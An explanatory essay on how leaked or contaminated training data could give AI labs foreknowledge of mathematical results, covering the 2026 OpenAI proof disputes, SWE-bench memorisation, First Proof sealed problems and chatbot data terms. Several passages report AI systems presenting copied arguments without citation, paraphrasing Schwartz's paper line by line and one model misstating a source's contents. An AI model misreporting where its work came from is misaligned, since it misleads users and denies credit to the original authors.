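# Can leaked or contaminated training data tell an AI lab what is about to be discovered, and how could anyone check?

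## What a leak into a model is, and what counts as knowing a result in advance

When a mathematician drafts an unpublished proof with the help of an AI tool, and the tool's maker announces a related result some weeks later, the maker's model may have found the result on its own, or the draft may have reached the model first. Two disputes in 2026 were about which of these had happened. One concerned OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. The other concerned its construction of the first known non-sofic group, an object in algebra. Notebookcheck reported that the group theorist Andreas Thom then asked publicly whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the construction.

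A "leak" can mean three things, each of which calls for different evidence: a draft was in the model's training data, the model looked the draft up while working, or someone at the company heard about it from a colleague.

### How information gets into a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. The Stanford mathematician Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes it as a function

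$$p_\theta \colon \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \longrightarrow \Delta(\mathcal{V}).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$ is the set of all finite texts built from them, and $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of all ways to assign the tokens probabilities that sum to 1. Given the text so far, the function returns a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. Outside information can therefore enter through $\theta$ during training, or through the input sequence when somebody runs the model.

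The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pretraining, they feed these to the model for weeks or months to produce a broad "base model". In post-training, they refine it with further training on selected data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. For mathematics, the reward often depends on whether the answer is correct. A stored answer used for that check can therefore shape $\theta$ even if the model never receives it as text.

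Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among its sources. It also lists web pages, partners' archives and, subject to privacy settings, people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. An idea that an older model learned could in principle pass to a newer one through synthetic data, even if the newer model's training data doesn't include the original document.

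Training also takes place over time, and developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. They may put one checkpoint to work while they train the next. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training its internal model since August 28, set it to work on open problems on September 1 while training continued, and switched to a further trained version partway through. Whether a draft was in the training data is therefore a separate question for each checkpoint. The time between collecting data and using the model can also be short. OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's data and September 3 as the day it put the model on the European market.

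The input sequence matters just as much. A model usually runs inside software that Liu and others call a harness, which runs searches, opens files, retrieves earlier conversations and puts the results in the model's input. None of this changes $\theta$, but a proof sketch in the input can steer the output as surely as one learned in training. A model's run-time access is the material it can read while solving a problem, and developers choose what that includes. OpenAI let its Navier–Stokes agents (copies of the model working with tools) read a stored copy of the internet. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI systems on 68 open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom cut off the network and supplied 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

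### A solution, a route, or the fact that there is one

Foreknowledge here means information about a result that a developer or its model holds before the result is public. The amount of information varies widely.

The largest kind of leak is the full solution, meaning a complete proof or a draft that needs only routine work to finish. A smaller kind, often more valuable per word, is the route, meaning the approach a proof takes. A route may fit into a sentence, such as a remark that a certain construction from number theory gives the counterexample. Whoever gets it still has to write the proof, but can skip the months of trying things that fail.

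The smallest leak is the bare fact that somebody has solved the problem. It contains no mathematics, but it is valuable because research problems are uncertain in a way that school and competition problems are not. Competition problems always have solutions, as Liu points out, but a research problem may have none, or none that existing methods can reach, and the standard axioms may not even decide the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom cite another collection of open problems whose makers estimate that 10–40% of its tasks are unsolvable in the form they require. Anyone who hears that a research problem has been solved faces less of this uncertainty, so for them it becomes closer to a competition problem.

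Such news may include the direction, meaning whether the conjecture turned out true or false. This is only one bit of information, but it can redirect half of an effort. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two for a proof that fluid motion stays smooth (A and B) and two for a disproof (C and D). OpenAI put separate groups of agents on the two sides. A lab that knew the direction could have put every group on one side from the start.

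These categories overlap. OpenAI's solution settles versions C and D and has an outside force acting on the fluid, so a person who heard only that "version C" had been settled would also have learned something about the method. Smaller leaks can also be harder to detect. A copied solution may share wording or notation with its source, and a borrowed route may share the source's structure, but knowing only that a solution exists may leave no trace in the resulting proof.

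### What the model holds and what the lab knows

It is tempting to treat "OpenAI knew" and "the model knew" as the same claim, and they can come apart in both directions.

A model can hold information that nobody at the lab has noticed. GPT-6 Astra's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens. If a token is roughly a word, one person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 76,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Researchers also can't simply read the information back out of $\theta$, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. A paragraph with the key idea for a conjecture could therefore stay in the model unnoticed until someone happened to pose that conjecture.

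Conversely, people at a lab can learn things from talks, rumours and email that were not in the model's training data. They can pass this knowledge to the model openly in a prompt, or without writing any mathematics, by choosing which problem to work on and how long to keep trying.

So a denial has to specify whom it covers. OpenAI's first account of the Navier–Stokes work stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the rival pair's work before publication. It added that the company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products (user data without names and account details) had helped improve its models. The first statement is about people and run-time access, and it could be true even if the pair's data had affected $\theta$, which the second statement is about. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding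 Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* recounts that OpenAI later ruled out any influence, including through training, from one of the two mathematicians' Codex prompts over the previous two months.

If the model learned a stranger's approach from a draft and used it, the result is partly due to that stranger, even if every employee at the lab acted in good faith. What the staff knew affects whether they are to blame, but not whether the model depended on the draft.

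### Independent discovery as a counterfactual

A result is an independent discovery if the model would have found it even if the other party's unpublished work had never reached the model or its developer. To apply this definition, we imagine removing the suspect material while keeping everything else the same. Published techniques stay, because anyone may build on them. We also have to remove any published solution to the same problem, because a model that reproduces a solution hasn't discovered it.

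Chance enters both training and the drawing of tokens, so the honest form of the question uses probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the effort succeeds with the suspect material present, and $p_0$ the probability that it succeeds without it. If the material never turns a success into a failure, the share of successes that depend on it is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

Suppose an effort would succeed 60% of the time with a draft in the training data and 45% of the time without it. Then a quarter of the successes depend on the draft, and any given success was probably independent. If the effort would succeed only 3% of the time without the draft, 95% of the successes depend on it. On this reading, independence is a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no answer depends on an unstated choice of threshold.

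The numbers mean little without a fixed computing budget and time limit. A sufficiently strong system might eventually settle almost any solvable problem, so every result would count as "independent" and the term would be useless. A fair comparison uses the same model trained without the suspect data, with the same computing power and the same few days or weeks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort took about 88 hours, and the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. Asking whether that group would have found the proof in that time without the suspect material is a much stricter test than asking whether some model would have found it by 2028.

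The definition also distinguishes contamination from dependence, which arguments about leaks tend to merge. Contamination means that the answer was present in the training data or the run-time material, while dependence concerns what effect its presence had. A draft might be among trillions of tokens and contribute nothing, or removing it might change little because the same idea was available in a recorded lecture. In either case the result passes the test, though the mathematician may still object that the draft was used without consent.

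A developer could in principle withhold far more than a draft from a model. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak to have a theorem prover decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous statement in number theory, from its elementary formulation, without outside data or theory. This is still only a proposal. To settle an ordinary dispute, a developer would have to retrain or rerun a model without the suspect text, which is expensive and has other difficulties.

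### Why a correct proof leaves its origin open

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in a form that Lean can check. Lean is a computer program that checks every step of a formally written proof to determine whether it proves the formal statement. In the set-up that Adamczewski and Bloom use, the checker receives a trusted statement and a submitted file. It confirms that the file proves exactly that statement, that it assumes only the standard axioms, and that every step holds when replayed from scratch. The check uses no information about the proof's history, so it cannot determine where the proof came from, including whether it was copied.

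The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Because formal verification is designed to work without trust in the author, it gives no information about the author.

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there was a leak than if there was none. A correct formal proof passes Lean with the same near certainty in both cases, so the ratio is 1. Someone who thought a leak was 20% likely before the check should still think it 20% likely afterwards.

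Jiang and colleagues separate evidence of where a result came from from evidence that it is correct. They note that a company may publish a checked proof while withholding the model, the prompts, the searchable material and the failed attempts. Outsiders can then reconstruct the proof without being able to rerun the process that produced it.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a user gives a model a conjecture from a list of open problems, and the model returns a correct proof. A reader later finds the same argument in a 1974 conference volume that the developer had scanned into the training data. The model had been trained on a full solution, and the lab didn't know. If the model fails when the volume is removed from its training data, it had reproduced the proof and discovered nothing, even though no one meant to deceive. If it still succeeds, it rediscovered an old theorem. The existence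 of the old paper isn't enough to show which happened. A milder version of this has occurred. Liu recounts that one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, which AI was thought to have newly solved, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

Suppose a model proves something new by combining an estimate from one published paper with a construction from another. A mathematician had the same combination in a notebook but never typed it into anything. There is no suspect material to remove from the training data, and the discovery is independent. Adamczewski and Bloom place such work towards the legitimate end of a spectrum that starts with plain reproduction, and they observe that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small tweak of known methods. A very short leak could therefore be enough to supply the missing idea. If the mathematician had once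 asked a chatbot whether the two papers fit together after a change of scale, and the question had gone into training, the proof could be word for word the same and use the same public ingredients, yet depend on that one leaked sentence. Whether it did depends on how likely the model was to try the combination without having seen the question.

In the last case, a lab hears that a rival has disproved a conjecture. It takes a model whose training ended before the rival began, cuts off its network access, asks it for a disproof and spends a hundred times its usual budget. The model finds one without drawing on any of the rival's work. But the definition covers the developer as well as the model, and without the rumour the lab might have tried something else, split its effort between proof and disproof, or given up after a day. If so, the result still depended on the rival, even though the model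 found its own route to it. OpenAI's own account is partly similar, whatever the truth about its training data, since it gives rumours as one reason for starting and a jump in its model's performance as the other. Examining the model would not help to establish whether the lab would have made the same attempt anyway. A document dated before the rumour, naming the conjecture and the computing power set aside for it, would help.

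## Answers already in public data, and sealed problems as the remedy

A real case from February 2026 resembles the invented one of the theorem hidden in a scanned conference volume. The mathematician Tamara Kolda had contributed a problem to First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research questions. The problem was to find a fast way to solve a certain very large system of linear equations. The best answer from a public model was correct and needed less computation than Kolda's own solution. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) print Kolda's comment that the answer held an insight that was obvious in hindsight but new to Kolda. Kolda then searched the web using a technical description of the idea and found it in a 2016 paper, which the model had not cited.

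### How an old answer passes for a new one

Such an answer starts out where people working on the problem don't look. It may be in a neighbouring field with its own vocabulary, or in a paper on another subject. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini model found an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper that solved one of the problems Paul Erdős left behind, apparently without its author knowing.

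The paper enters a model's training data, or the model opens it during a search. When a user poses the problem, the model can connect it to the paper by content, even if the paper uses different terms and never mentions the problem. The model then writes the argument in the notation of the question. Training adjusts the model's parameters without recording which document caused which change, so the model may give the argument without naming a source. The user searches for the problem by name, finds nothing, asks experts to check the proof, and announces a discovery.

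The rewording isn't always thorough. For First Proof's second round, in June 2026, the geometer Richard Schwartz posed a variant of a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that several AI solutions followed the phrasing of Schwartz's earlier paper, in places line by line. These solutions reused terms particular to that paper, such as "T-patterns" and "bends", and even its letter labels, but never cited it. The organisers write that this would have counted as plagiarism in a human's submission.

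### Copies, paraphrases and near-duplicates in benchmarks

Developers first encountered the problem in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. The simplest form is an exact copy of a question and its answer in the training data, which a developer can often remove by searching for matching text. A paraphrase or translation gets past that search. A near-duplicate is harder to classify because it is a different question that can be solved with the same trick. Training is meant to teach a model to use what it learned on one problem to solve another, so it isn't obvious that a near-duplicate counts as contamination.

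The best-documented case of copying comes from software. OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each built from a bug report in an open-source Python project and the fix that a human programmer wrote. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its own fix must pass hidden tests. All of this material is public, and people copy and discuss it widely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

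One was that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. It found material defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, a solution could pass some tests only if it used a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

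The other reason was that models remembered some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A second model graded how much task-specific information came out, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5's questions had given too much away. All three models could reproduce the human fix, or details of the task text, word for word for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code. Gemini 3 Flash returned the new line of code and its exact position in the file when given little more than a task's ID.

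The faulty tests helped detect whether a model had seen the answers. Passing a fair test is weak evidence of that, because a good programmer can do it. But when a test requires an arbitrary name that appears only in the hidden tests, hardly anyone could guess it, so a model is much more likely to pass if it has seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

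The best scores on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training. It published examples of recall but no count of the remembered tasks, so how much recall inflated the scores remains unknown. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of recall and no complete fix recited from memory. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

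Contamination in competition mathematics usually comes from near-duplicates. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has new questions every year, and AI developers use them as a fresh test. Within days of the February 2025 exam, Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, pointed to a post by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos about similar problems that had been online for years. Another participant in the discussion understood that Papailiopoulos had checked three questions at random and found that all three already existed. The report is second-hand and the sample is tiny, but it is still some evidence that such overlap is common. If only a third of the questions had similar problems online, three random picks would all have a match less than 4% of the time.

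Joseph Myers, who worked on problem selection for the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, replied that the committee that year had rejected some candidate problems because they had appeared in journals of the 1930s and 1940s. Known problems had still appeared in the Olympiads of 2004, 2007 and 2018. Myers didn't think it unfair to human contestants if an AI system recognises such a problem, since a contestant who recognises it also gets full marks. That seems right for a contest, but people read a benchmark score as a forecast of how the model will do on problems with nothing similar online, and recognition makes that forecast too high.

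### Erdős problems that were open only on a list

Research problems have no answer key, so one may be listed as open even though a solution has been published. Thomas Bloom, co-author of *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that tracks the 1,179 problems Erdős left. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 on the site looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which replied with a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, as Howlett recounts.

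According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers that Bloom hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post. The model had searched the literature well, but the announcement misdescribed the result. The correction came quickly because the model had supplied references. If it had written out ten proofs in new notation without naming sources, Bloom would have had to find the papers himself before he could object.

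By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column. Howlett describes most of that help as a stronger kind of literature search. In many other cases a model had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two it had produced an original proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input. A count of "problems solved with AI" therefore combines very different achievements.

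In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao speaks of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Problem 339 is an extreme case, because a finished solution was already in print. The 1981 remark is nearly as extreme, though somebody had to notice what it implied. Schwartz's Möbius band question was less contaminated. Its answer was unpublished, but the proof of a closely related theorem was in a journal. Schwartz had predicted that a system would have to either invent its own proof or recognise the earlier paper and translate its argument into a new setting. Three of the four AI systems in that round solved the problem, all by translating the earlier argument.

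Another First Proof question shows how fine the distinctions can be. Joe Kileel, who had published the third-order version of a theorem with two co-authors in 2024, asked for a fourth-order version and remarked that a model that found the 2024 paper would have a head start. The best AI answer used the same algebraic relations as Kileel's solution but proved the decisive property by a different argument. New combinations of known techniques lie towards the far end of the spectrum.

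A case from biology falls in the middle. In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose research hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade on the question of how certain stretches of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and they had tested the system on it. These stretches make their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. The researchers' unpublished answer was that the stretches can take tails from many different phages. After two days, the system ranked that hypothesis first. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

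New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described these stretches of DNA taking phage tails. At that time the group believed that the tail had to come from a phage infecting the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together. The public record is therefore enough to explain the hypothesis without any leak of the unpublished work. The system still went a step beyond the 2023 paper, possibly because it ignored a limitation that the biologists believed in.

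Adamczewski and Bloom list contamination among five weaknesses in the evidence from announced AI results. The others are that developers don't report failures, don't disclose costs, leave the extent of human help unclear, and rarely compare models on the same problems. A controlled test can remove those four, but contamination depends on which problems go into the test.

### First Proof and the note on Hairer's website

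A sealed problem has a solution that has not been published, so no model can have read it. First Proof began with ten such problems. Eleven mathematicians took questions from their own current research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online, in a talk or in any public forum. They published the questions with encrypted answers in early February 2026 and released the answers in readable form on February 13. Encryption hid the answers from contestants and prevented the mathematicians from changing their solutions after seeing the models' output. The organisers deliberately kept the interval short. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that a week was less time than Williams and a co-author had needed for their own question, which made it unlikely that people without AI could find the proofs in time.

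The group tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI before settling on the ten. They dropped any question if a model found an existing answer that the question's author hadn't known about. To do this, they had to type unpublished questions, though not their answers, into commercial systems. They switched off the option to share data for training but noted that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

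Public models did poorly in tests on February 4 and 5. The best answers from GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think were correct on two of the ten questions, Kolda's and Kileel's. On a third question, they stated the right theorem but sketched or garbled parts of its proof. OpenAI also tried an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it says that at least five of the model's ten attempts are probably correct and that it no longer believes a sixth is.

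The two scores aren't comparable. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training. It could solve two of the problems at the start and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. The organisers kept their own answers encrypted during the contest, but the questions were public, and people were sharing attempted solutions on social media and a chat server. Nothing indicates that any of this got into the model's training data. But an outsider would need OpenAI's data records to rule it out, because the model kept training during the contest and encryption protected only the official answers.

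The seal failed on one question. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, had asked whether a certain random field keeps the same sets of probability zero when shifted by a smooth function. A solution appeared online within days. Hairer had overlooked a partial proof on his website, and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, held a copy. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the partial proof as a very short sketch with far less detail than a published article.

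In their tests, GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly stated that it contained a detailed proof. The leak was partial, and the model failed to turn it into an acceptable answer. The leak was also easy to spot because the model cited the note. A model that had filled in the sketch and left out the reference would have been credited with a discovery, at least until someone else found the page. The mathematician who proved the theorem had forgotten posting the sketch, and the trial runs with AI hadn't revealed it either, so an assurance that an answer "was never online" may be wrong.

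The First Proof organisers also deliberately told the models, in their prompts, that each question has an answer, and everyone who read the announcement knew that a short proof existed. The scores therefore measure how well a system finds a proof when it is told that one exists.

### What changed in the later rounds

For the June round, the organisers tightened secrecy by asking contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through services that retain no data. They ran the April trials on the same terms, which ruled out GPT-5.5 Pro because no provider offered it without data retention. Two candidate problems were dropped at that point, one because a model had immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because an AI literature search had found a reference from which it followed quickly. Contributors also had to register in advance a description of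 their proof's strategy, novelty and difficulty, which referees could compare with the models' approaches.

First Proof also ran the systems itself this time. Each system got a fresh rented computer and 24 hours for one attempt at the ten problems, with no human intervention. Only systems that call publicly available models could enter, which excluded unreleased models like the one OpenAI had used in February. About thirty mathematicians refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, absence from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The evidence for that absence is the contributors' word and the trial runs, since nobody outside the companies could search the training data.

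| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | the participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | informal discussion | blind refereeing | blind refereeing, negative scores possible |
| Public models, single query | 2 of 10 (best answers of two models) | 5 of 10 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |
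| Best other entry | at least 5 of 10 (OpenAI, unreleased model, some human steering) | 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil) | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

ProofCouncil is an academic team's harness that calls several commercial models. The June figures are inferred from First Proof's (2026) press release on the October round, according to which ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than before. *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six passes for the harness and four for GPT-5.5 Pro in June, but it analyses only nine of the ten problems, which probably accounts for the difference. The rise across a row of the table is not a clean measure of progress, because both the problems and the rules changed. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the June and October rounds for the same reason.

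The strongest evidence of discovery in June is one AI system's proof that a certain randomly driven equation can't settle into more than one long-run statistical state. Jonathan Mattingly and two co-authors had already proved this, but it took them four to five weeks and their combined expertise. The system used a different approach, which impressed the referees. Because of that difference, and because the human proof was unpublished, the system is very unlikely to have copied it. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry.

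In October the referees scored attribution separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Attribution matters because an old idea looks new when its source is missing. If a model solves seven problems but cites properly in only four answers, readers have to trace the missing sources themselves.

A sealed problem can serve only once. First Proof published the June solutions and referee reports on June 10, so anyone who uses those problems now has to keep the published answers from influencing the results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which turned the June answers into a test of automated proof checking, blocked the First Proof website and the code-sharing site GitHub, then audited which pages the AI agents had visited. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure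 for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), posted in October, reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten June problems with web search switched off. That setting prevents the system from looking up the solutions at run time, but whether the underlying model's training data included them depends on when its data collection ended.

Sealed problems may also be hidden from the public but not from the AI developer. The problems in the original FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, are private apart from a dozen samples. But Abouzaid and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and their solutions.

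### Problems that nobody has solved

Another way to keep answers out of the training data is to choose problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has about 50 of these from working mathematicians. *About FrontierMath* explains that the collection is meant to supply a "denominator". Impressive AI results show that such results are possible, but without a fixed list of attempts nobody can tell how common they are.

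Open problems are hard to grade because there is no known answer to compare against. Epoch AI restricts the set to problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. This excludes most open problems, which require a general proof. Each problem in the set needs its own checking program, and in July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their programs couldn't identify correct solutions reliably enough.

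Adamczewski and Bloom got round this by requiring proofs in Lean. With one attempt at each of their 68 Erdős problems and a budget of $300 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra resolved two problems, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, with larger budgets and a total cost of over $220,000, raised GPT-6 Astra's count to five. Some successes were repeatable, and the model disproved one conjecture, problem 74, in all six attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted the six disproofs into three distinct arguments. A single remembered text would be more likely to yield the same argument each time.

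A problem labelled "open" may already have a published solution that the literature search missed, as the October 2025 episode showed. Bloom lowered that risk by choosing well-known problems, most of which mathematicians have worked on for decades. A greater concern is that somebody may have most of a proof in a private draft, which might reach a developer through user data if that person works with AI tools. First Proof can ask its ten sets of contributors to keep their problems away from chatbots, but nobody can ask that of everyone who might be working on a famous conjecture.

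Open problems also lose their value as tests once somebody solves them. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a growing library of problem statements in Lean, hides existing proofs from the models it tests. This prevents models from looking up the proofs during the test, but they may have already seen them in training.

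### Models whose training text stops at a date

One can also restrict the model instead of sealing the problems. If its training text ends on a certain day, every later discovery becomes a sealed problem with a known answer. RealMath, a benchmark that Abouzaid and colleagues describe, applies a mild version of this by taking questions only from papers posted after a model's training cutoff. The weakness is that mathematicians give talks, circulate drafts and post early versions before the date on the final paper.

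Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more ambitious version. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be remarkable, though the model would have earlier work to build on. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. The theory would therefore lie towards the end of Tao's spectrum where a solution recombines known ideas, and anyone who told the model which ideas to combine would be giving it much of the solution.

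In December 2025 a group led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models of this type, with 4 billion parameters, intended for historical research. The group trained them from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of old text, with separate versions whose text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Large current models train on trillions of tokens, and a model of this size is unlikely to do original physics. The shortage of text is inherent in the method, because an earlier cutoff leaves less to train on. Dating the text also takes work. A 1960 reprint of a 1905 paper may carry a modern preface, and a single misdated textbook could expose the model to the theory under test. Later knowledge can also enter if the builders teach the model to hold a conversation using examples written by a current one.

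The choice of question is another source of foreknowledge. Someone who asks a model trained on text up to 1911 about gravity, rather than about one of the many questions from that year that led nowhere, already knows where the discovery was. A fairer test would mix the gravity question with many that led nowhere and record how the model divides its effort among them.

### From a sealed score to a particular result

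Sealed and open problems have shown that AI systems can find proofs that nobody had published. This affects how surprising an honest success would be when a result is disputed. Let $p_1$ again be the chance of success with the suspect material present and $p_0$ the chance without it. A success then favours a leak by a likelihood ratio of $p_1/p_0$. Suppose $p_1$ is 90%. If a model without the material would succeed only 3% of the time, the ratio is 30, and someone who initially thought a leak 10% likely should now think it about 77% likely. If the model would succeed 60% of the time without the material, the ratio is 1.5 and the 10% rises only to about 14%.

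A good record on sealed problems raises $p_0$ and so weakens the argument that the model couldn't have found a result alone, but it doesn't give the value of $p_0$ for a particular theorem. First Proof's problems have human proofs of a few pages, and a score of seven out of ten on those is weak evidence that a model could solve a problem specialists had failed to solve for decades. The tests also use particular released models with fixed budgets, while a contested result may come from an unreleased checkpoint with thousands of agents.

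Even an exact value of $p_0$ would not establish what a model had been trained on before it produced the disputed proof. A model that could have found the proof alone may still have had a stranger's draft in its training data, just as a student who can solve every problem on an exam may still have seen the answer sheet. No test on other problems, however well sealed, can show whether the training data included such a draft.

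## How users' unpublished work could reach a model

Suppose a mathematician working on a counting problem notices that one troublesome case disappears if you count colourings modulo 3 instead of modulo 2. They give a chatbot a 12-page draft containing this remark, then test examples with a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run code. For a model to use the remark in a proof for somebody else, the company would have to keep the conversation. It would then have to train a model on the text or something derived from it, or let a model read the text while working.

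### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The setting that allows this, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. By default, the company doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which programmers use to send requests directly to a model. API customers can choose to share data, which OpenAI then uses to inform evaluation and training.

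Anthropic asks users to choose whether it can train on their data. Its *Is my data used for model training?* describes the rules for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions run from those accounts. When Anthropic (2025) introduced the current terms, existing users had to pick a setting to continue using Claude after October 8, 2025. Google ties training to a setting called "Keep activity", which it explains in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

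The terms in late 2026 compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user allows it | May train on them while "Keep activity" is on |
| Work accounts | No training by default | Separate commercial terms | Terms may differ for work and school accounts |
| What opting out covers | New conversations | Previous and new conversations, for future training | Future conversations |
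| If the user sends feedback | May train on the whole conversation | May train on the whole conversation | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Chats outside the saved history | No training on temporary chats | No training on incognito chats to improve Claude | No training on temporary chats |

The companies differ most on conversations from before the user opted out. Anthropic promises not to use previous chats for future training once the user turns the setting off. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's also covers only future chats, though users can delete older ones. None of these opt-outs removes a conversation from a model already trained on it.

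Even a careful user could easily overlook some of the exceptions. The ChatGPT opt-out doesn't change Codex's separate setting for training on full environments, the workspaces in which the agent runs. If a mathematician who has opted out clicks "thumbs up" because the chatbot found a mistake in a proof, the entire conversation, including the draft, may become available for training. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work, such as Daybreak, even when the main setting is off. This last exception is meant to strengthen defences against cyber misuse, so it is unlikely to matter for a draft in pure mathematics.

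### What deletion and de-identification leave behind

If a mathematician shares unpublished work with a chatbot and later deletes the conversation, the company may still hold a copy without their name attached. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows training. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

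Courts can also make a company keep users' data for longer. A legal order in The New York Times's case against OpenAI required the company to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that obligation ended on September 26, 2025. Such an order may preserve a dated copy of a conversation that someone could later compare with a proof, though keeping a conversation isn't the same as training on it.

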